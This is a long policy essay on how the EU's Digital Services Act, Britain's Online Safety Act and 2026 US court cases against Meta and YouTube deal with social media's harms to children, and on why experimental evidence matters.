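| Service | Proceedings opened | Date of fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | €120 million |
| Temu | October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | €200 million |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | €550 million |

X sold its "blue checkmark" to anyone willing to pay, which the Commission considered deceptive because users took it as proof of identity. Pingen (2026) adds in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's advertisement archive was unreliable and hard to examine. The Commission also found that X gave researchers too little access to public data.

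Temu was the first company fined for a bad risk assessment. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that Temu underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products and did not properly examine how the site's design helped to spread them. Investigators posing as customers ordered goods from the site. Many of the chargers they bought failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys were dangerous. "Risk assessments are not box-ticking exercises," Virkkunen said. The case against AliExpress also included accusations about illegal products.

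These purchases let the Commission compare Temu's assessment with the facts, because an outsider can find a fault in a charger by examining it. Examining a sample of teenagers would not show which of them TikTok had made unhappy, so the Commission would need the results of experiments to challenge TikTok's "Medium" rating as convincingly as it challenged Temu's estimates.

Fines have led to some changes. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying, and in October it accepted Temu's. Firms can also avoid a fine by settling early, as TikTok did over its advertising archive in December 2025. Meta likewise agreed to make it easier for users to report illegal posts and appeal against its decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

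The courts have not yet settled how far the Commission's powers extend. X and its owner, Elon Musk, have appealed to the EU's General Court. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases filed on 16 February 2026 and quotes X's description of its appeal as the first legal challenge to a fine under the Act. Other firms have disputed whether the strictest rules apply to them. Peers reports that Zalando and Amazon both lost in the General Court and appealed to the Court of Justice, and that the General Court rejected a challenge by the pornography site Stripchat in October 2026. None of these cases decides whether the Commission can order a platform to stop using infinite scroll.

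### Letting researchers run experiments

Outside researchers could supply some of the missing evidence. While the Commission was still drafting its rules on access to data, *Social Media Governance Policy Brief* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., 2024) argued that the rules should let researchers run A/B tests on the platforms. Knott, Pedreschi and their colleagues were advising the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. One of them, Jonathan Stray, had studied the new measures at Facebook and YouTube. The group hoped for "a public science" of platform effects, in which independent researchers would choose the questions and publish the answers.

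Lubin and Gilbert start from the Act's wording, which requires firms to assess risks that stem from their services. They argue that only a comparison between versions of a service can show which harms it causes, and that summary data, however detailed, cannot. They compare relying on such data to giving researchers the results of a drug trial without telling them who took the drug and who took the placebo.

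Knott and colleagues add that tests are needed for remedies as well as harms. Firms know how to run these tests but have little commercial reason to look for harm or publish what they find. The audit rules already allow auditors to run experiments, but auditors need an established method to follow, which researchers would first have to develop.

Knott and colleagues give two examples of what such tests can reveal. In an Instagram experiment, hiding like counts reduced a measure of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on overall well-being. A long experiment at Twitter showed that ranking posts by users' behaviour gave them far more political content than listing the newest posts first. For the Twitter study, researchers reanalysed a test the company had already run for its own purposes. Knott and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to do the same and to request new tests.

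Platforms have several grounds for objecting:

- *Trade secrets.* Knott and colleagues reply that researchers can compare two versions of a feed without seeing any code. This protects the algorithm, but the result may itself be valuable. A rival would like to know that a certain feature keeps people watching 5% longer.
- *Privacy.* Researchers need only averages over large groups, so they need not learn what any one person watched. The platform would still have to store people's answers if a test asked about depression, and those are sensitive medical information.
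- *Consent.* Knott and colleagues think researchers should obtain explicit consent for the tests they initiate, although firms rely on their terms of service for their own. People who agree may differ from those who refuse.
- *Cost.* Tests take up engineers' time and alter what users see. Knott and colleagues would limit their number and choose among proposals much as public funding bodies do, but they do not settle who would pay the platform's costs.

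Tests that require consent can still be large enough. If only 1% of TikTok's roughly 136 million monthly users in the EU agreed to take part, and all of them answered the survey, there would be 1.36 million volunteers, enough for 17 separate tests with 39,200 people in each arm. At the same rate, a platform with 45 million users could run five. A test limited to 13-year-old girls in one country would have far fewer volunteers, and researchers would usually need their parents' permission too.

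Knott and colleagues also propose safety checks before any test reaches the public. Researchers would try a change on a simulated version of the platform where one exists, then on the firm's own staff, and only then on users. The whole plan would undergo an ethics review.

The data access rules, which have applied since 29 October 2025, give researchers part of what Knott and colleagues wanted. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and is studying a systemic risk in the EU or the measures against one. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* describes a shared online portal for applications and common tools for vetting them. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, but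 it must suggest an alternative.

The preamble to the rules lists A/B test results among the data researchers may request. Researchers could therefore ask a platform for the results of its existing tests of autoplay or notifications and reanalyse them. The rules do not entitle them to have the platform run a new test, or to add a question about mood to one already under way.

Researchers will therefore depend on what the firm chose to record. If it measured only engagement, they will be like drug researchers, in Lubin and Gilbert's comparison, who know who received the drug but have no record of anyone's health. Even so, ordinary usage data could answer some useful questions. A test of notifications that recorded when people opened the app would show whether the notifications kept teenagers up at night, even if the firm had never checked. But researchers have to know that a test exists before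 they can ask for its data, and the Act, unlike Minnesota's law, does not require platforms to publish a list of their experiments.

### Who sets the limit?

Each firm still chooses its own measures under the Act, although the Commission can reject them later. The Commission criticised TikTok and Meta for ignoring night-time use, which in effect told every large platform to include it. This is a slow way to set a measure, since the firms learned of it in 2026, after several yearly assessments. They may still persuade a court that they were free to leave it out.

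The firms also do most of the measuring, but the Commission has begun to check their work with its own purchases and test accounts. It sees far more than the public does. Commissioner Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that she could not comment on findings during investigations because they remain confidential (Virkkunen, 2025, *Parliamentary question*). Confidentiality protects a firm that may turn out to be innocent, but if an investigation takes two years, parents have to wait that long to learn what the Commission has found.

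Nobody has set a level of harm, such as a rate of lost sleep or depression, that automatically requires a firm to act. A firm breaks the Act if it assesses a risk carelessly or does too little about it, and the Commission decides case by case what is careless or too little. It is therefore hard for a firm to know in advance whether it has done enough, and for a critic to prove that it has not.

The EU has begun to set standards for product design. The European Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. A year later, it cited them when it told TikTok that posts from minors' accounts should by default be visible only to people the minor has accepted. In September 2026 it proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children. According to Martin, officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired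 this provision.

Design rules are much easier to enforce than a limit on harm because an inspector with a phone can see whether autoplay is on. They also mean children don't have to wait for scientists to agree. But a platform could obey every rule without its users sleeping any better. The Commission will not know whether it has regulated the right feature unless someone compares users before and after the change, or with and without it.

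## Britain's Online Safety Act

Under the EU's Act, each firm decides how to reduce the risks it finds and learns later whether the Commission approves. Britain's Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, gives firms much more detail in advance. Ofcom, the regulator for broadcasting, phones and online safety, writes codes of practice that list safety measures. The law treats a firm that adopts all the relevant measures as having met its duty. This detailed public standard covers firms' actions, not the results, so a firm could meet it while children still saw harmful material.

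### From the Act to a teenager's feed

The main duties took effect in two stages, starting with those on illegal content, such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist material. Firms had to assess the risk of users encountering this content, and HSF Kramer's *Online Safety Act illegal harms codes of practice is now in force* reports that the codes on reducing that risk came into force on 17 March 2025. Firms also had to work out whether children were likely to use their services. If so, they had until 24 July 2025 to assess the risks to children, according to RPC's *The Online Safety Act*, and their duties to protect children began the next day.

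Those duties cover much material that is legal. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) explains that firms must run proportionate systems meant to keep "primary priority content" away from children of all ages. This category consists of pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. For other harmful content, such as bullying, firms must protect the age groups at risk.

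The duty on self-harm content would reach the video app's feed like this:

1. The firm assesses how likely children are to encounter self-harm content on the app and rates the risk.
2. If the risk is medium or high, the children's code recommends keeping clips that are likely to promote self-harm out of children's feeds.
3. The firm needs to know which users are children. Ofcom expects the riskiest services to use "highly effective" age checks, such as estimating a user's age from a scan of the face.
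4. Engineers train software to recognise the clips and leave them out of the feeds of users it takes to be under 18.

Under section 49 of the Act, providers of regulated user-to-user and search services are treated as complying with a duty if they adopt the measures a code recommends for it. A firm can use other measures if it keeps a record of them, as Mishcon de Reya's *Online safety* (2025) explains, but they must be capable of meeting the duty.

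Suppose the app correctly identifies 90% of its child users, and its software catches 95% of self-harm clips. Of every 100 clips that would otherwise have reached children, about 14 or 15 still do. Ten go to children whom the app misclassifies as adults, and the software misses the other four or five. Better age checks would therefore help more than better clip recognition, which is one reason Ofcom puts so much emphasis on them.

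The duty concerns how the firm designs its systems, so one child seeing one clip does not prove a breach. None of these steps requires the firm to find out whether the filter reduces depression or self-harm among its teenage users.

### Listed measures or results?

The Act encourages Ofcom to write its codes as lists of specific measures. It requires the measures to be proportionate, technically feasible, and clear and detailed enough for firms to understand what they involve in practice. "Expose fewer children to self-harm content" would probably be too vague. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* compares the codes to a "safe harbour" and treats the first set as a starting point. In November 2026 Ofcom strengthened its rules on child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

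Lists work well when the measure nearly guarantees the result. An official can find out in a minute whether a pornography site checks ages. The ten most popular pornography sites in Britain, which account for a quarter of visitors to adult sites, now have age checks. In September 2026 Ofcom fined the provider of a smaller site £700,000 for lacking them and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced age checks (Ofcom, 2026).

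Feeds are harder to regulate because a platform can have a filter that works badly. Campaigners and academics in the Online Safety Act Network have argued that the codes should focus on outcomes, and that the safe harbour gives firms little reason to do more than the codes list. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a charity that commemorates a girl who died by suicide at 14 after seeing harmful content online, wants Parliament to strengthen the Act against "algorithmically-driven cumulative harm". This harm is structural, so a rule about individual clips can easily miss it.

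Firms can improve how they handle complaints without improving the results. Among children who reported harmful content, the share told by the platform that it would look into the matter rose from 13% to 27% after the children's duties took effect. But removals became less common, according to the Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds*. Only about one in eight children who saw harmful content reported it, so both findings are based on few answers.

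A duty judged by outcomes would have its own problems. A small forum could not afford the surveys. The cheapest way for a large platform to reduce children's exposure to self-harm content would be to hide everything that mentions the subject, including advice from people who have recovered. This is a serious concern because the Act's definition of a regulated service, quoted in Open Rights Group's *Free expression online*, covers almost any site where one user may encounter what another has posted, with exceptions such as email. Listed measures give speakers some protection, since Ofcom can build safeguards into them, and a firm that adopts those safeguards counts as having met its separate duty to protect free expression.

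Parliament could combine the two approaches for the largest platforms. Ofcom could register test accounts as 13-year-olds, linger on sad videos and count the self-harm clips that followed, much as the European Commission did with TikTok. If the feed kept supplying such clips, the firm would lose the safe harbour until it fixed the filter. This would test only exposure, but it would not require withholding a safeguard from real children.

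### What children said they saw

Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares two surveys, one from before the duties began and one from about four months after. The first covered 1,396 children aged 11 to 17 in spring 2025, and the second covered 1,625 in November and December. Both asked about the previous four weeks.

| What children reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content, when shown a list of types | 70% | 73% |
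| Primary priority content | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Inappropriate content that upset or scared them or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

Chance could explain the first two differences, but probably not the last two. The fall from 29% to 24% may mean that children saw less of the worst material, although Ofcom warns that they may not accurately remember what they saw or how it made them feel. The results for the duty traced above are discouraging. The share of children who had seen suicide content stayed at 6%. The share who had seen self-harm content was 11% before the duties, and Ofcom's report gives both 11% and 14% for the period afterwards.

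Children still most often came across harmful content while scrolling their feeds. Among those who had seen primary priority content, the share who had seen some on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%, while the shares for YouTube and Facebook each fell by seven percentage points.

These figures could hide a large improvement, because the survey counted a child who saw one self-harm clip the same as a child who saw fifty. If clips reach children at random, cutting the average number each child sees in four weeks from 20 to two would only reduce the share who see at least one from nearly 100% to about 86%. Ofcom is considering asking about repeated exposure in future surveys, which would make such an improvement much easier to detect.

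There was also no comparison group, because the duties began everywhere in Britain on the same day. Between the two surveys, a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk, and a 17-year-old told Ofcom that footage of the shooting had appeared in his TikTok feed. Events like this can increase children's exposure to harmful content even if the rules are working. The survey therefore cannot establish the Act's effect, but it gives no sign of the large fall in exposure that supporters had hoped for.

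Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* reports that families saw more child-friendly content and more limits on risky features, but that children still encountered harmful content and age checks often did not work.

### Ofcom and the large platforms

Ofcom began by obtaining more than 100 of the firms' own risk assessments and found "unacceptable issues" with many of them, according to its *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026). Many firms changed their risk ratings after Ofcom criticised them, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, made significant changes to several of its own. This was quicker than the EU's formal proceedings, but parents could not see which ratings had been wrong.

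In March 2026 Ofcom wrote to the firms behind Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and gave them seven weeks to say what they would change. The results in May were mixed:

- *Grooming.* Snap agreed to adopt all of Ofcom's recommended measures to stop adult strangers from contacting children. Meta agreed to some of them, and Roblox added to protections it already had.
- *Feeds.* Meta promised to extend Instagram's stricter content settings for teenagers to Facebook. TikTok and YouTube promised nothing new and maintained that their feeds were already safe for children.
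- *New features.* All the firms agreed to tell Ofcom when they had assessed the risks of a significant change, except TikTok, which would do so only "where required".
- *Minimum ages.* None of the four services that bar children under 13 convinced Ofcom that it could keep them out.

Ofcom headed its demand about new features "An end to product testing on children". Taken literally, this would forbid the A/B tests that Lubin and Gilbert proposed. Ofcom is right that firms should not use children to discover obvious dangers. But a written assessment can only predict how 13-year-olds will respond to a feature. If the prediction is wrong, launching the feature to everyone exposes more children to it than a test would, and leaves no unexposed group to compare them with.

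Ofcom stressed that its report on the replies did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. On 16 July it opened a formal investigation into TikTok, covering harmful content and age checks. TikTok guesses users' ages partly from their behaviour, and Ofcom doubts that this works well enough. TikTok said it was "confident that we meet our Online Safety Act obligations" (V2 Radio's *TikTok being investigated by Ofcom over child safety measures*). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to block a service in Britain.

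The fines so far have been much smaller. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter sent to a House of Lords committee on 6 October, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained that early enforcement had focused on smaller, risky services, mostly based overseas, and that some of them had arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement. Ofcom cannot have a site blocked just for failing to pay. Large firms usually have British assets that bailiffs can seize, so the TikTok case will be a better test of whether fines change behaviour.

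Ofcom chooses the safety measures that firms should adopt and the questions it asks children in its surveys. Firms assess their own risks, and Ofcom checks some of the assessments. Anyone can read the survey results, but much of what firms tell Ofcom remains confidential, and only TikTok published its own response to the March demands. No level of exposure, depression or lost sleep automatically counts as too high, so the 73% in Ofcom's survey does not by itself lead to a penalty. Firms face penalties if their systems are inadequate or they ignore a request for information.

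### Keeping under-16s off social media

The government has since chosen a simpler approach for younger teenagers. *Childhood first* (2026), a press release from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, describes regulations that will require platforms to stop under-16s from having social media accounts, starting on 26 May 2027. The government expects the ban to cover eleven services, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. It applies to services that let users see one another's content and either have an infinite feed or combine persuasive features, such as visible likes, with prominent ways to interact. Messaging apps are exempt. The government also plans to turn autoplay off and overnight curfews on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, who could change both settings.

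The ban replaces the question of whether a feed is safe enough for a 14-year-old with an easier one, whether the 14-year-old has an account. Nobody has to define an acceptable amount of self-harm content or wait for experimental results. The ban also has strong public support. In the government's consultation, nine in ten parents backed it, and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms (DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026)).

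But age limits already exist, and children ignore them. Ofcom found that in the past month 84% of children aged 8 to 12 had used at least one of five large services with a minimum age of 13, though some were on YouTube through accounts that their parents supervised. The Act did not require firms to enforce those limits with effective checks. The new regulations do, but some children will get past the checks. A 14-year-old whom TikTok mistook for an adult would lose the protections meant for teenagers. Firms would also have less reason to make feeds safe for an age group that is not allowed to use them.

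Keeping children off social media also affects adults. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reports that Ofcom has backed four kinds of age check and that many adults will have to verify their ages. The government says many others will not have to, for example because they have had an account for more than 16 years. TikTok users cannot qualify this way, because the app has been in Britain for only about eight years. Firms can avoid asking for documents by inferring age from behaviour, but that reduces users' privacy. The researcher Victoria Baines told DESIblitz that some platforms may need more data on "what a user is watching, engaging with, and chatting about".

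Britain is copying Australia, whose ban on accounts for under-16s began on 10 December 2025. In January 2026 Australia's eSafety Commissioner said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the firms acted, but one child can have several accounts and open new ones. Baines said in May that Australia had struggled, as Britain had, to keep underage children off platforms. Like Facebook's count of deleted posts, the account total does not measure whether children are sleeping better or feeling less lonely.

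Whether a ban improves children's lives is a separate and important question, because a ban that worked would take whole classes off social media together, which the earlier experiments could not do. That might bring larger benefits, or it might cut off isolated teenagers from the only people they talk to. To find out, researchers will need to survey children's well-being before May 2027 and for several years afterwards. They would have had a much better comparison if the ban had started in a few regions first, but it will start across the whole country on the same day.

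## Two 2026 court cases over harm to young users

The EU and Britain wrote rules for platforms before fining them, but American courts have mostly had to apply general laws that don't mention autoplay or infinite scroll. Negligence law requires firms to take reasonable care not to injure people. Consumer law forbids them to mislead customers, and public-nuisance law forbids them to interfere unreasonably with rights that everyone shares. Meta lost under all three in 2026. A jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, found on 24 March that it had misled young users, and a Los Angeles jury found it negligent the next day. In August a judge in Santa Fe ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance.

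### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff in Los Angeles was a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley in news reports. She said that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed the companies' design of the two services, including infinite scroll and, according to The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial*, autoplay and recommendation systems.

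No statute told the jurors whether a platform may use such features. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) instead put seven questions to them about Meta. The first two concerned negligence and the rest concerned failure to warn:

1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
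4. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did Meta fail to warn of it adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform company have given a warning or instructions for safe use?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

A yes to either question 2 or question 7 was enough for the jury to award damages. The jury answered yes to all seven questions, and did the same for YouTube. Good Morning America reports that ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two sided with the companies. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.

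The standard in these questions is what a reasonable company would have done. It can cover a feature that no legislature has considered, but the companies learned what it required only years after they had designed the features. Another jury could hear the same evidence and disagree, as two of these jurors did. The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Fortune (2026).

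The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and held Meta 70% responsible ($2.1 million) and YouTube 30%. It also found clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. That finding allowed punitive damages, which came to another $3 million.

Six million dollars is a trivial amount for Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, so the verdict matters more as a guide to other cases. If 2,400 similar lawsuits each ended in the same award, the total would be $14.4 billion, although many plaintiffs will have weaker or different cases.

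On 9 June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

A second Los Angeles trial ended without testing the verdict. Meta settled with an 18-year-old plaintiff during jury selection. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap then settled with her and a 16-year-old girl during the trial. A settlement can compensate the plaintiffs, but it gives other firms no finding about which features were unreasonable.

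### New Mexico against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes the case's two phases.

In the first phase, a jury decided whether Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting or failing to disclose risks on its platforms. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state would not have used the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. They settled on 75,000, about 38% of the state's 195,000 Instagram users aged 13 to 17. They imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, for a total of $375 million.

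This measure concerns what teenagers would have done with better information, so the jury could count a violation even if the teenager was not harmed. It can also produce very different penalties. In October 2026 another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about misleading Facebook users over privacy, misinformation and other matters. Hendricks (2026) explains in *No corporation is too powerful* that the jury in that case had found nearly 44 million violations of the same act. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219 billion, but the judge reduced it.

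In the second phase, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which New Mexico's courts define as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. Earlier nuisance cases had involved a noisy dance hall, a leaking sewage plant and an unlicensed doctor. The state's nuisance statute also requires the defendant to have acted knowingly and without lawful authority, while the older judge-made rule does not require knowledge. Biedscheid found that Meta had violated both the statute and the judge-made rule.

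Meta compared itself to a factory. It argued that a court may order a factory to stop polluting and clean up, but should not close the factory or make it pay for illnesses it did not cause. It also argued that many separate private injuries do not add up to a violation of a public right. Biedscheid used the same comparison against Meta. He described the pollution as psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children, and said it had spread beyond Meta's users to schools, hospitals and the police.

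This reasoning is too broad, because almost any common source of illness burdens schools and hospitals. It could arguably make fast food a public nuisance. Some courts have resisted stretching the law this far. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, ruling that public nuisance law did not cover the sale of opioids.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's $375 million. The fund includes $420 million for treating young people and $90 million for screening. The rest will pay for prevention, referrals and running the programme. The state had wanted 15 years of spending, but Biedscheid allowed five. He also excluded the cost of new clinics and reduced the amount because other platforms shared the blame.

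He also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must stop most push notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default, and limit each teenager to 90 hours a month across both services. Many of the measures came from Meta's own proposals.

Meta said after the March verdict that it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. Its duties under the August order last five years, but time during any appeal does not count toward that period if Meta posts a bond.

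### How the claims got past Section 230

For most of the internet's history, both cases would probably have been dismissed early. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of what others post. A girl who develops an eating disorder after watching dieting videos, for example, generally cannot sue Instagram for hosting them.

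The plaintiffs therefore sued over the design of the companies' platforms. In Los Angeles, the court told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*. New Mexico's complaint likewise accused Meta of designing harmful products and deceiving people about them.

Biedscheid relied partly on *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 federal appeals court decision. A Snapchat filter showed how fast a user was moving, and the plaintiffs said it encouraged dangerous driving. That danger did not depend on what anyone else had posted. Infinite scroll is harder to separate from content, because an endless feed keeps people awake only if it contains posts they want to see. But a design can add to the harm even when the posts stay the same, and an A/B test could measure how much autoplay adds.

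He also cited *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a choking "challenge". A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover them. That argument is risky for plaintiffs, because if recommendations are a company's own speech, the company can claim First Amendment protection instead.

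Both laws limited what Biedscheid could order. He agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations help make the platforms compulsive, but he did not order Meta to change them. Doing so would directly affect how Meta presents posts, and restricting only Meta could drive teenagers to its competitors. The attorney general had asked the court to make Meta remove such features (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

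Targeting push notifications and like counts was legally safer because they have less to do with content. Yet Instagram had found in its own experiment that hiding like counts did not change users' overall well-being. The law thus led the judge towards like counts, whose removal may do little good, and away from the recommendations he considered harmful.

A higher court could still reject the distinction between design and content. On 10 August the federal appeal court for the western states declined to hear an early appeal by Meta in a large group of similar lawsuits. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court regarded Section 230 as a possible defence against liability, but not as immunity from being sued. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that about 2,400 suits could therefore proceed without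 a ruling on whether Section 230 would eventually defeat them.

### One person's illness

Meta argued that Kaley's difficulties came from a turbulent home life and that "not one of her therapists identified social media as the cause", according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). YouTube said it was more like television than social media. Its data showed that she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for an average of about one minute a day since the feed began in 2020.

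The jury could accept either argument and still find against the companies, because it had to find only that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her illness, not the only cause or the main one. An unhappy home and a compulsive app can both contribute to the same depression, and the home may make the app harder to resist. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, answered Meta's point about her family with the company's own research on children who had been through adverse experiences, according to Overturned's *Meta to Make Platform Changes and Pay Nearly $1 Billion*.

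A feature can make one person ill even if its average effect on a population is tiny. Suppose that it makes the health of one teenager in 200 much worse, by two standard deviations, and doesn't affect the others. The average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, and an A/B test would need about 157,000 respondents in each arm to detect that reliably. The companies could truthfully say that research had found no clear average effect, and the one teenager could still have a good case.

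Conversely, population figures alone would not win a plaintiff's case, even if they showed widespread harm. If social media caused a quarter of all teenage depression, that would be a public health disaster, but a depressed teenager chosen at random would probably have been depressed anyway. A civil plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so the jury would need evidence about her in particular, such as how her use changed, whether the use or the depression came first, and whether she felt better when she stopped.

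### A whole state's mental health

New Mexico's claim did depend on the population, and the two sides' experts disagreed about what the research could establish.

Zachary Ward, a health scientist, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico school students for the state's attorney general. He estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. He also estimated that social media accounted for 26% of cases of depressive symptoms among young people, 20% of cases of anxiety symptoms and 15% of cases of sleeping less than eight hours. Jean Twenge, a psychologist, testified that long-term studies and experiments also pointed to a causal effect of social media on depression.

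Meta's experts Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi replied that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis.

A simplified calculation illustrates their dispute. In the same survey, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. So for every 100 heavy users who would have had symptoms at the lighter users' rate, 136 did. If social media caused the whole difference, it accounted for 36 of those 136 cases, or 26%. If half the difference had other causes, the share would be 18 of 118, or 15%.

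Ward adjusted for other differences between the students, but only those the survey had recorded. A one-time survey also cannot easily show whether social media made the students depressed or depressed students turned to their phones.

Experiments in which adults gave up Facebook or Instagram offer a rough check on Ward's figure of 26%. If a quarter of people have symptoms of depression, and everyone's mood improves by 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations, about 5% to 11% of those with symptoms would no longer have them. That is less than half of Ward's figure. His may be too high, but the experiments can't establish this, because the adults gave up one service for a few weeks, while Ward was estimating the effect of all social media on teenagers.

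Biedscheid accepted Ward's estimates and found the approach of Meta's experts too restrictive. He also noted that Steinberg, Auerbach and Baiocchi do not regularly treat patients. This is a poor reason to discount them, since a doctor who sees a depressed girl cannot observe how she would be without Instagram. The better reason is that a court has to act on the balance of the evidence, while a scientist can wait for definitive evidence.

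Meta also argued that no single app explains the mental health of teenagers. The judge's findings support much of this. He accepted that poverty, abuse and violence put young New Mexicans at risk, and that far more American teenagers use YouTube every day (73%) than Instagram (50%). But New Mexico law requires only that Meta's conduct be a significant link in the chain of causes. The judge borrowed a rule from injury cases that a defendant has to "take the plaintiff as he finds him", so the population's vulnerability did not excuse Meta. He also relied on a California case that held several paint companies liable for lead paint although none had caused the whole problem.

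The reply is stronger against the amount of money. Ward estimated the effect of social media as a whole, and the ruling contains no comparable estimate for Instagram or Facebook. Biedscheid used Meta's market share to reduce parts of the fund, but Meta's share of the harm may differ from its share of the market. He thought Instagram might do more damage than its popularity suggests, because school staff had described it as their biggest problem.

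### Does liability discourage research?

In New Mexico, much of the evidence came from Meta's own files. Biedscheid cited a presentation on the teenage brain, a study of late-night use, and testimony about a 2018 report that described autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like". The state would have had less to quote from a company that had never studied these subjects. On this view, the courts are treating companies that study their effects worse than companies that don't.

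The third question in Los Angeles partly addresses this problem because it covered what Meta knew *or should reasonably have known*. A company therefore cannot escape liability merely by avoiding research that a careful company would have done. The same is true under New Mexico's judge-made nuisance rule.

Knowing about a risk can still make a company's legal position worse. In the Los Angeles case, punitive damages doubled the total award. They required proof of malice, oppression or fraud, which is easier to establish against managers who read a warning and ignored it.

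Suppose a company that owns a video app thinks there is a 20% chance that a new feature is harmful. If it is, the company expects to pay $100 million in damages if it never tested the feature and $200 million if it tested it and ignored the result. Keeping the feature without testing it therefore has an expected cost of $20 million. If the feature is worth $60 million in profit, testing it and dropping it if it is harmful has an expected cost of only $12 million, so testing is cheaper. If the feature is worth $150 million, the expected cost is $30 million if the company tests it and drops it when harmful, and $40 million if the company tests it and keeps it anyway, so not testing is the cheapest choice.

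In this example, liability discourages research only when the feature earns more than the damages a company would owe if it did not know about the harm. Courts could weaken the incentive to avoid research by awarding higher damages against companies that should have tested a feature and did not. Research can also help a defendant. YouTube used its own records to argue that Kaley had barely watched Shorts, and a company with a sound experiment showing no harm would have a much stronger defence than one with no evidence.

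Lawmakers could also require companies to measure their platforms' effects, so that no company gains by choosing not to. Lubin and Gilbert propose this, and Minnesota has begun to do it for the results of experiments.

They could also protect research done in good faith. American courts usually refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, because they do not want to discourage repairs. A 2005 federal law similarly keeps many hospital reports to patient-safety organisations out of lawsuits. Full secrecy would serve platforms' users badly, since they learned about Meta's studies largely through leaks and lawsuits. A narrower rule could protect a company from punitive damages if the company promptly gave its results to a regulator and acted on them.

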